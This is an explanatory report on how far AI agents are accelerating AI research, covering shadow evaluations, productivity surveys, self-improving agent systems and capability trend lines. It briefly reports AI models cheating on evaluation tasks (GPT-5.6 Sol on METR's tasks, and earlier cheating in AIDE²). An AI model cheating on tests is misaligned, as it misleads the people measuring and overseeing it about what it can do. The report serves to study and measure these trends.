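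This shows that an AI system can write a paper good enough to pass review at a workshop, where standards are lower than at the main conference. But acceptance is not a reliable measure of how good the research was, because reviewers often disagree. NeurIPS, another large conference, has twice tested its review process by sending the same papers to two separate committees. According to Kirgis and colleagues, about half the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been run again. Producing papers automatically is also cheap, so a developer can submit many and announce only the successes.

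Kirgis and colleagues tried a different method, which they call shadow evaluation. They found two research teams that had submitted papers to NeurIPS 2026 but had not yet made them public. They gave an agent the main question from each paper and asked the original researchers to grade its answer as they would a conference submission. The agent could not look up the answers, and the graders had spent months on the same questions.

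One question was how the "personas", or characters, that language models adopt are structured and how far a developer can control them. The other was how to detect when a model built for tables of data is receiving data unlike what it was designed for. This could happen to a hospital's model when the hospital starts admitting a different kind of patient. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, with $3,000 to spend on running it and additional credit for experiments.

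The agents handled the engineering well. They searched the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and their initial ideas resembled those of the human researchers. But the papers were poor. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personas paper got a 2 and the data paper got a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents went wrong mostly in deciding what to do next. The personas agent planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. The tables agent tested a few possible signals, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal existed. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this "a huge leap". AI reviewers kept rejecting both agents' drafts, often for the reasons the human graders later gave. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started again with a new approach, though both finished with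 more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, and they might have preferred their own way of answering the question. The core team also discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. To check whether the harness had caused the failure, the team repeated the data question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness. That agent used real data, whereas the first agent had relied mostly on artificial examples. It spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days and also failed to make an original contribution.

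Newer models might do better. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model at the time, whose abilities in frontier AI research the company had deliberately limited, and GPT-6 Astra came out a month after the study. In trial runs, switching off the model's extended reasoning made the papers much worse. Still, two different models could run experiments but failed in much the same way at deciding which ones to run.

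### Research taste

Researchers call this missing ability "taste". It includes judging which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an idea. Anthropic tried to measure a small part of it using its researchers' real sessions with Claude. The company picked 129 moments when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction. For each one, it showed a model only what had happened up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than what the researcher had done.

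In November 2025 the best model won 51% of these comparisons, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview won 64%. But Anthropic had chosen moments when the researcher made a poor decision, so a model could win just by suggesting something ordinary. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models won only about 20% of the time.

We can combine the two figures to see what they imply. If *w* is the share of a researcher's decisions that are poor, the model would win this share of all comparisons:

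0.64 × *w* + 0.20 × (1 − *w*)

This reaches one half only when *w* is about 0.68, so following the model would be better overall only for someone who chose badly about two times in three. The estimate is rough because real decisions do not fall cleanly into two groups and the judge was an AI. But results on the difficult moments are trending upward, and a researcher could benefit from some of the model's suggestions well before it made sense to follow all of them.

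Anthropic argues that research taste may matter less than people think. Ideas as important as the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, most progress comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, which agents do well. Anthropic also thinks models may learn taste, just as they learned to explain jokes after failing at it for a time.

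Kirgis and colleagues accept that nobody knows how much progress at the frontier depends on open-ended research. Anthropic's argument is plausible for small improvements, but its staff now have far more ideas and projects than they can pursue. Choosing among good ideas becomes more important when there isn't enough computing power to pursue them all.

### Is AI research scale-free?

Schmidt's example of a million agents assumes that AI research has clear metrics for progress, and parts of it do. An agent can check in minutes whether a change makes a program run faster. Post-training a small model takes hours, but an automated test can grade the result. These tasks come close to meeting the conditions for a scale-free domain.

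A computer can also score the largest training runs automatically, by measuring how well the model predicts text. But each trial is slow and expensive, and a gain on a small model may not hold at full size, as with the method that Anthropic tried on Sonnet 4. A million agents could produce small-scale results much faster than any company could test them on large models.

There is no score for choosing a research question. Der Spiegel (2026) quotes a researcher, Yang, who says that people still decide which part of the code an AI should improve, and that AI is not yet good enough at judging its own results. Yang says the improvement loop may stop after one round if a system cannot tell whether its results are good.

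AI reviewers might eventually supply the missing signal for training better research agents, if they can tell good papers from bad. In the shadow evaluations, the AI reviewers that served as the agents' own referees never accepted the agents' two papers, both of which were bad. With no good paper to compare, the experiment can't show whether these reviewers would have rejected anything. They were also too generous, mostly returning a "weak reject" where the human graders saw no case for acceptance. One outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave this too much weight.

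AI research is therefore only partly scale-free. Agents can already do much of the engineering at the speed of their computers, but people still choose most of the questions, and the most important results have to wait for large experiments.

### Are improved agents better at improving?

Improvement is recursive in a strong sense only if the improved system is also better at making the next improvement. A direct test would have the old and new versions each try to improve a third system from the same starting point and with the same computing budget, then compare the results. A higher score on ordinary tasks is not enough, because a system can get better at those tasks without getting better at improving other systems.

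The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Sakana AI and the University of British Columbia introduced in 2025, keeps a growing collection of coding agents that rewrite their own harnesses. The system tests each new version on programming problems and builds further versions from the successful ones. It more than doubled its score on SWE-bench, the exam based on real bug fixes, a gain of 30 percentage points. Because rewriting a harness is itself a programming task, an agent that gets better at programming may well get better at improving itself. Gains in skills outside programming, such as writing poems, would not make an agent better at editing its own code.

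In Weco AI's AIDE², an inner agent does machine-learning research, and an outer loop rewrites that agent's code and keeps a change only if it beats the previous best. According to Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026), Weco published the results in July 2026 and called them the first experimental evidence of recursive self-improvement. In eight days without human help, the system overtook a harness that experts had tuned by hand for two years. Huxiu reports that it produced seven successive improvements, that the gains carried over to unfamiliar tasks, and that cheating became less common. But nobody showed that the later versions were better at producing improvements than the earlier ones, so AIDE² does not pass the test. *Bilevel Autoresearch* (2026) has a similar design, in which an outer loop reads the inner loop's code and logs, then writes new search methods for it.

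The agents in *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) come closest to passing it. In the original Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote a fixed procedure for choosing what each agent should try to improve. Hyperagents can rewrite that procedure too. Each one is a single program in which one part does the task and another part modifies the whole program, including the modifying part. Over many rounds, hyperagents added useful features such as a lasting memory and a record of which changes had helped.

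The researchers then took hyperagents that had developed while reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots, and moved them to a new job, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. The hyperagents were still effective at generating better agents for this job. Zhang and colleagues found that nearly all the benefit came from the part that makes modifications. This is evidence that a system became better at improving, not just at its task.

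The evidence is also limited. The language model inside the hyperagents never changed, and neither did the tasks or the scoring method, which people had set. Zhang and colleagues write that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement". A fixed scoring method may itself limit improvement, because progress slows or stops once an agent has learned everything the score can measure. *The Red Queen hypothesis* (University of Cambridge, 2026) describes this problem and a new method meant to avoid it.

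Attempts to improve a harness can also fail for the same reasons as other research. After their trial runs, Kirgis and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5, a stronger model than the one in their experiment, to fix the harness. The model relied too heavily on a single run and made sweeping changes that did not solve the main problems.

The evidence is weaker for improvements to the models themselves. Newer models are better at training other models. GPT-5.5 averaged 27.5 on the Qwen3-4B exams, and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 36.5. But OpenAI built GPT-5.6 with both human and AI work, so we cannot tell how much of the gain came from GPT-5.5's help. The models trained in these tests are also far too weak to do the agents' job, so the process stops after one step.

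One way to lengthen it would be to train a model to do post-training. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) builds a large supply of practice tasks for this and records agents' attempts at them as training material. Researchers would still have to show that the resulting model could train a better successor, and that this successor could do the same. Wen's September survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), finds that some systems have become better at producing later improvements in limited settings, but that none has been shown to accelerate reliably.

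## How much faster do AI agents make AI research?

AI agents can already run experiments and fix bugs, but it is hard to tell how much this speeds up a company's research. Estimates made in 2026 for Anthropic alone range from about 1.5 times to 12 times, partly because people use "productivity" to mean four different quantities.

The effect of AI agents on AI research can be measured in four ways. The amount of code written is the easiest to count. A person's output is the useful work one researcher gets done in a week, and the increase due to AI is called uplift. Research labour is the combined effort of a company's whole staff, including planning, meetings and checking each other's work. The pace of AI progress is how quickly the company's models improve.

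A large increase in code usually produces a much smaller increase in progress. A researcher whose agents write eight times as much code might get only two or three times as much useful work done, because coding is only part of the job. If the whole staff became twice as productive, the models might improve only about 30% faster, because experiments would still wait for computers.

### Amdahl's law

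Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the pace of the whole. Anthropic applies this rule to its own organisation.

Suppose a research project takes ten days. Eight go on writing code and running tests, and two on deciding what to do and discussing the results. If agents make the eight-day part ten times faster, it takes 0.8 days. The project now takes 2.8 days, so it is about 3.6 times faster, not ten times. In general, if *p* is the share of the original time that gets faster and *s* is how many times faster it gets,

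speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p* / *s*)

Even if the coding took no time, the two days of deciding and discussing would remain, so the project could become at most five times faster.

| Share of the work that gets faster | Whole project, if that share is 10 times faster | If it is 100 times faster | If it is instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 4.8 times | 5 times |
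| 95% | 6.9 times | 16.8 times | 20 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |

Once agents are ten times faster at coding, a company gains more by giving them another kind of work than by speeding up their coding further. In the example, the share of project time spent on deciding and discussing rises from a fifth to more than 70%.

Anthropic's engineers began to produce more code than their colleagues could review, so the company had Claude read each proposed change before it was merged. Anthropic tested this reviewer on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the Claude website. At OpenAI, several teams held office hours to help researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026 as agents took over the troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding the sessions.

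The law assumes that people keep doing the same mix of tasks. In practice, they do more of whatever has become easier, which makes productivity hard to measure.

### Eight times as much code

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its main codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. This is a big change in how people work, but we can't tell from the share alone how much more they produce. An engineer who used to write 100 lines a day might now type 10 and have Claude write 90. Another might still type 100 and have Claude add 900. Claude's share is 90% in both cases, but the first engineer produces no more code than before and the second produces ten times as much.

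The extra 900 lines may also be worth little. In October 2025 Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that even if AI wrote 90% of a company's code, its engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of very low-value code.

Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it measures quantity and not quality.

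Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out what the eightfold increase implies for a researcher's output. The simplest version of the calculation assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, and that their output depends equally on code and on everything else they do:

output = code^0.5 × other work^0.5

If code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8. Kwa also varied how easily code and other work could replace each other, and the answer stayed close to 2.8 except in the extreme cases.

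The calculation also suggests that other work is not a rigid bottleneck. If every piece of research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, someone who used to spend half the week coding could at most double both, even if writing code took no time, and would have no use for eight times as much code. This holds only if researchers write code because it helps their research, and Kwa accepts that some may write it because it has become fun.

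AI-written code may also be wordier. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers allowed to use AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task. If Anthropic's code now uses 1.83 times (the middle of that range) as many lines for the same work, the real increase in code is 4.4 times. With that increase, a researcher's output rises by only 1.8 to 2.1 times in a version of the model where AI helps less with the most important code. Researchers also use AI to write things they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that diagrams how a project's tasks depend on one another.

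Kwa's central estimate is that coding agents alone make Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive. Others at METR disagree. The estimate leaves out any help with work other than coding. A simple version of the estimate gives 2.8, which would rise to 3.2 if AI also made that other work 1.3 times faster.

### What researchers say about themselves

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower but finds it plausible that many of its technical staff do their core work several times faster.

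People can misjudge how much AI speeds up their work. In an early-2025 trial, METR randomly chose which tasks 16 open-source developers could use AI for. The developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. The tools have improved a lot since then, and Anthropic's staff have much more practice with them, so the slowdown is out of date. The gap between the developers' estimates and the measured result is still a reason to distrust self-reports. Such trials have also become harder to run, because developers no longer want to work without AI.

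Researchers may also report how much time AI saved when the company cares about how much value it added. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the job would have taken a person four years. If we count that as four years saved, the uplift is huge. But Anthropic gives this as an example of work that would not have happened otherwise, so it may have been worth far less to the company than four years of an engineer's time.

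METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, asking how much faster they did their tasks with AI and, separately, how much more value they produced. The median answer was three times for speed and between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on the wording. METR thinks value is much closer to a person's contribution to research, but harder to estimate.

Even the answers about value may be too high. METR examined the seven people who gave the highest estimates, could see public work from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff, who know about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. The sample was also not representative. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and those who like AI tools may have been more willing to answer.

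METR (2026) also tried to avoid self-reports. In February, it used 5,305 records of seven of its technical staff working with Claude Code. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and METR compared this with the time actually spent. The estimated times ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times the actual times. The records cover only tasks that staff chose to do with AI, which are likely to be those where it helps most, so their work as a whole must have sped up by less.

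Anthropic's earlier surveys were weaker than the one in March. Those for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 each had fewer than 20 respondents. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report, which relied on such a survey, and criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the report's conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low, but because of other evidence.

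### Why Redwood doubts the fourfold figure

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a stricter definition of uplift, called serial labour acceleration. This is how many times faster Anthropic's staff would have to be at everything, including thinking, writing and meetings, for the company to get as much done without any AI as it does now. Redwood's best guess for Mythos Preview was 1.55 times, or about 1.75 times for research engineering alone, though it had low confidence in both figures.

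One reason to doubt the fourfold figure was that Anthropic at first published almost no details of the survey, such as the exact question or how long people spent on it. (It gave more in the system card for a later model, Claude Opus 4.7.) Someone who says "four times" may mean that this week's tasks would have taken four times as long without AI. That is a much weaker claim than a fourfold gain in productivity, because without AI the person would have chosen different tasks. Anthropic did ask about projects that people would have worked on anyway, but we don't know how carefully respondents kept to that. Redwood also believed that employees who thought about the question in detail would put the figure closer to 1.5 than to 4.

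A real fourfold acceleration would also have been hard to reconcile with Anthropic's other statements. Redwood calculated that it would have made overall AI progress almost 1.8 times faster, but Anthropic was saying at the time that the speedup from AI was "well short of" a doubling.

### How much work do agents do alone?

A company can also measure the share of research that agents complete with only high-level human supervision. At Anthropic, this share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, according to a September report by Favaro and Wright that Chan and colleagues cite.

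We can use Amdahl's law to roughly estimate how much the 26% share speeds up research. If agents took over 26% of the work completely, and people were no faster at the other 74%, the staff would get through everything 1 / 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. The total gain should be larger because people also use AI for the rest, but it could be smaller if much of what agents do alone is work that nobody would have done before. It is clearer that the speedup is growing than how large it is. If the share kept rising at the same rate, agents would be doing half the work by early 2027.

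OpenAI's figures for August also show a rapid change in the use of agents. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day on agents, at the prices the company charges outside customers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. For every eight-hour day a person worked, agents ran for the equivalent of 3.1 such days. Until June, agents had run for less total time than people had worked.

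Running time measures effort, so an agent that spends eight hours without making progress counts as much as one that finishes a week's work in that time. OpenAI's data on experiments come closer to measuring research output. The number of experiments per researcher running them reached its highest level since the company began counting in January 2025. But OpenAI also acquired much more computing power over that period, so agents may account for only part of the increase.

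Over six months, people also had to help the agents at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, which is consistent with their weakness at choosing research directions in tests. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise by less than these figures, because the tasks hardest to automate will become the bottlenecks.

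### How much labour does it take to double progress?

Researchers need computers to test their ideas, so doubling their labour doesn't double the rate at which they find improvements. Redwood uses a formula of the same kind as Kwa's:

research speed = labour^0.55 × experiment computing^0.45

Each quantity is a multiple of what it would be without AI. If people work four times as fast but have no more computing power for experiments, research goes about 2.1 times as fast (4^0.55).

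Better research is also only one source of AI progress. Redwood attributes about two-thirds of it to better algorithms and one-third to larger training runs, which faster researchers do not enlarge. So

pace of AI progress = 2/3 × research speed + 1/3

Putting different amounts of labour into the two formulas gives these results.

| Labour | Research speed | Pace of AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.55 times (Redwood's guess for Mythos Preview) | 1.3 times | 1.2 times |
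| 4 times (Anthropic's survey) | 2.1 times | 1.8 times |
| 5.3 times | 2.5 times | 2 times |
| 40 times | 7.6 times | 5.4 times |

Redwood therefore guesses that a labour acceleration of about five times would double progress. Kwa gives a lower figure, about 3.5 times, but only for doubling research speed. In the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, doubling overall progress takes a labour acceleration of about eight times.

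Anthropic's estimate was much higher. The company wrote that doubling its overall progress would take an uplift "roughly an order of magnitude larger" than the one it observed. If the observed uplift was fourfold, doubling progress would take an uplift of about 40 times. Redwood's formula gives 5.4 times faster progress for that much labour, though Redwood does not rely on it for changes this large.

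The two sides may disagree about how much labour matters. Redwood uses an exponent of 0.55 for labour but considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. Labour would have to rise 3.7-fold to double progress at 0.7, and 21-fold at 0.3. Anthropic's 40-fold figure would require an exponent of about 0.25, which would mean that progress depended almost entirely on computing. Alternatively, Anthropic may not have taken its own survey literally. If the real uplift was about 1.5, ten times that is 15, which is within Redwood's range. Anthropic has not published the model behind its estimate, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

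Anthropic treats a doubling of the rate of progress due to AI as a warning threshold. In its public risk report in August, the company put the speed-up from AI at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of the report put the central estimate just below twofold and called it plausible that the company had passed that level. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July had already crossed the threshold.

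METR wrote that review as part of an eleven-week study inside Anthropic. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

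Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses that estimate to work out how much research labour must have increased. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the removed evidence. If overall progress has doubled and training runs are growing no faster than before, algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so labour must have increased by a factor equal to the square of that speedup, or four to nine times. Redwood's figure of about five falls within that range.

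Cotra then raises the estimate to perhaps ten times, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, and after several months it takes more labour to keep the same pace. Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12 times from the company's internal models, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to this estimate. But self-reports have been too high before, so the match does not strongly support the estimate.

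A tenfold acceleration of labour would be a huge increase from Redwood's figure of 1.55 in the spring. Anthropic did have better internal models by the autumn, and agents were doing far more of the work. But some of the difference may come from errors in either estimate. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt, whose formula Redwood uses, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Greenblatt may have underestimated the agents, or METR may have overestimated the pace or AI's share in it. A direct measurement of labour would help to settle this, but so far the public has only surveys and counts of code.

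### Could one company run millions of researchers?

Schmidt guessed that a company could run "maybe a million" research agents. Chan and colleagues reach a similar or larger number by dividing the text a company's computers can generate in a day by the text an agent needs to do a researcher's daily work.

Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens a day. In a test made up of AI research tasks, models produced an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, and Chan and colleagues take this as the equivalent of one researcher's day. The number of researchers is then

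10,000,000,000,000 / 500,000 = 20,000,000

The estimate of 20 million could be too high or too low by a factor of about ten, so the range is 2 million to 200 million. The leading companies currently employ thousands of researchers.

The estimate assumes that agents are as good as expert researchers, which today's are not, and need no more computing power than today's models. An expert-level agent might well need a larger model or much more thinking. If each day of research took 100 times as much computing, there would be 200,000 agents instead of 20 million. The estimate also assumes that all the computing power OpenAI has for running models goes to research, leaving none for customers. If only a tenth of it went to research, there would be 2 million agents.

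OpenAI is currently far from using millions of agents. An organisation of 3,000 people with 3.1 agent-workdays per person would have the equivalent of about 9,300 agents working full-time. Even if the company can afford to run millions of agents, they are hard to use at that scale while they still need regular help from people.

Twenty million researchers would not work several thousand times as fast as today's staff, because many would try the same ideas and some steps have to wait for the results of others. Redwood thinks multiplying the number of staff would help much less than multiplying everyone's speed by the same factor, and Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have sped up as much as it has by hiring more people, however many. Chan and colleagues add that even a vast number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. The agents would also have to share the computers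 used for experiments. If 3,000 people use those computers now, each of 20 million agents would get less than a six-thousandth of the computing power a researcher has today.

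## Has AI capability already begun to rise faster?

If AI agents speed up research, the resulting models should improve faster, and outsiders can partly measure whether they do. They score each model, plot the best models' scores against their release dates, and fit a straight line whose slope is the rate of improvement. If two lines fit clearly better than one, the rate has probably changed, and the date where the lines meet is called the break point.

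### Time horizons

A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person, so METR pays specialists to attempt most of the tasks and times them. It runs each AI agent six times on every task and fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the horizon, and *b* sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of about 17 hours at a 50% success rate, but only about three hours at 80%.

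A horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents usually finish several times faster than people. The tasks are self-contained and can be scored by a computer, and most come from software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The people METR times are new to the problem, like contractors on their first day, so an employee who knows the code would often need less time.

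From 2019 to early 2025, horizons doubled about every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. METR's current fit for models since 2023 shows horizons doubling every 129 days (95% interval: 104 to 158 days), or growing about sevenfold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, put the growth at tenfold a year, doubling about every three and a half months.

The line therefore did get steeper, but too early for research agents to be the cause. According to Anthropic, Claude 3 Opus could manage tasks that take a person about four minutes in March 2024, so a model like that could not have done much AI research.

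Horizons are much less useful for measuring progress in 2026, because the test is now nearly too easy for the best models. Only five of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, and METR warns that measurements above that length are unreliable. Its 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. That range spans three and a half doublings, or about 15 months of progress on the current trend. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes METR's Joel Becker as saying that adding or removing one task could have moved the estimate from 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. Longer tasks would help, but a single 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000 in wages, and few good programmers can spare a month for it.

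Cheating makes the problem worse. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol is about 11 hours if it counts cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it excludes them, and more than 270 hours if it counts them as successes. METR considers none of the three reliable. By early October 2026 it had published no reliable horizon for any frontier model newer than Mythos Preview, so the horizon data cannot show whether progress has sped up since the spring.

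### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, avoids the ceiling by combining more than fifty benchmarks. It uses item response theory, a method that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. Each model gets a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D*, and the method looks for the values that best explain all the results:

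expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a* × (*C* − *D*)))

The number *a* measures how sharply a benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Suppose models A and B both have scores on an old benchmark, and B and C both have scores on a harder new one. B's two scores show how much harder the new benchmark is, so we can compare A with C even though they share no benchmark. When every good model gets full marks on a benchmark, Epoch can add harder ones and keep the same scale.

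The units are arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only differences between models are meaningful. The essay *General capability* points out that the choice of scale also affects what counts as acceleration. Progress that is twice as fast on one scale may not be twice as fast on another. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about 5 hours and Opus 4.6 about 12. That step is bigger than all earlier progress when measured in hours, but it is only 1.3 doublings, and many doublings came before it.

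The best public models improved at a steady rate on Epoch AI's scale for almost two years. Epoch finds that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. These models work through a problem in writing before answering. To check for a later change, we split Epoch's data at the release of GPT-5. The top score rose at 14.8 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and at 14.9 points a year from then to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

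In September 2026 Epoch AI's Alexander Barry and Jaeho Lee ranked GPT-6 Astra first with 166 points, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164, which was still close to the old trend line. Claude Fable 5.2 then scored 174 in November, according to Globaia, a website that charts global trends using Epoch's data. The old trend line would have reached about 168 by then. The six-point gap is large, but it comes from one model. Some of it may also be an artefact, because Epoch recalculates the whole index whenever it adds models or benchmarks, and this can move scores by a few points.

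### The break at Mythos Preview

Anthropic had reported a similar jump in April. It calculates its own version of the index, often called AECI, for its models. According to the online explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Few results link these internal benchmarks to the public ones, so AECI and ECI scores are not comparable.

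In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic fitted two straight lines to its scores and divided the later slope by the earlier one, repeating this with different break points. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives two of the results.

| Where the break is | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
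| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

Moving the break by ten weeks changes the answer from "almost twice as fast" to "more than four times as fast". The earlier slope hardly changes because it depends on many models. The later slope in the second row depends almost entirely on how much one model, Mythos Preview, improved on its predecessor.

Small changes in a score or an announcement date can change such a slope considerably. Forecasting AI Futures read the scores off Anthropic's chart as about 153 for Opus 4.6 and about 161 for Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced the models 61 days apart, which gives a rate of roughly 48 points a year. (Anthropic's fitted figure is higher, and Forecasting AI Futures suspects that its chart readings are off.) If Mythos Preview had scored three points lower, the rate would be about 30. If it had scored the same but been announced a month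 later, the rate would be about 32, even with no difference in the pace of research.

Choosing the break after seeing the data is also a problem. Scores always scatter around a line, so a search for the largest change in slope will tend to pick a point just before a score that is high by chance. A break chosen in advance, for a reason unrelated to the scores, would be much stronger evidence.

These choices strongly affect forecasts. Forecasting AI Futures used a roughly threefold speed-up, in the middle of Anthropic's range, and calculated what would happen if the time horizon doubled every month. In that case, by the end of 2026, AI would complete tasks that take a person more than five years. The author did not think this likely, and Anthropic wrote that it did not know whether later models would continue the trend.

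### Did later models stay on the steeper line?

Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after Mythos Preview and found that it was about one point above the old trend, compared with almost six points for Mythos Preview. But Opus 4.7 is weak evidence about the frontier, because it was not Anthropic's strongest model and came too soon after Mythos Preview to have benefited much from that model's help.

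By the autumn there were more models to measure, and Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave a ratio of about 1.7, according to Mowshowitz. METR then added newer, unreleased Anthropic models. It found that scores had risen by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year since, a ratio of 1.9 with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports.

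One big jump could still produce a ratio above 1 for a while. If a company normally improves by 15 points a year and one unusually large model adds six more, it gains 21 points that year, 1.4 times its normal pace. Over two years it gains 36 points, 1.2 times its normal pace. The jump's effect on the measured slope fades over time, unlike the effect of a lasting change in slope.

Mythos Preview was about six points above the old trend line, so a single jump, with no faster improvement afterward, should have given Anthropic a ratio of roughly 1.4 by October 2026. METR's estimate is 1.9, and 1.4 falls just outside its 95% interval but within the range that other methods gave. Mowshowitz argues that a single jump would be a reasonable conclusion from the public models alone, but that the internal models rule it out.

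AI capability may have both jumped and begun to rise faster. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's data and found that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits quite well. dprkay also noticed that two of the internal models share dates with public ones, and took them to be other versions of the same underlying models. If so, METR has fewer independent data points than appear on its chart.

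Epoch's public scores provide a check that does not depend on Anthropic's private benchmarks. Anthropic's best public model improved by about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. The rate since then is 22 points a year if we measure to Fable 5 in June 2026, about 18 to Fable 5.1 in September, and 24 to Fable 5.2 in November. Anthropic's public models have therefore improved faster since late 2025, but the new rate is anywhere from 1.4 to 1.9 times the old one, depending on which endpoint we choose.

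### What else could have made the slope steeper?

More computing may explain much of the jump at Mythos Preview. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the model cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests it was about five times larger. An unusually large increase in training gives a company some of its future progress early, but the company cannot repeat the increase every few months. Todd also notes that Anthropic had been behind on the index and may simply have caught up.

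Computing is a weaker explanation for the whole year. METR, which saw Anthropic's internal figures, ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause, according to Globaia. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) reports that time horizons and training compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, and derives from a model of research spending that the two must grow in proportion. Under that model, time horizons can grow faster only if training compute does too. If Anthropic's capabilities did speed up without faster growth in training compute, the relationship no longer held there, at least for a year. METR's finding doesn't rule out that more computing for experiments helped researchers find better algorithms.

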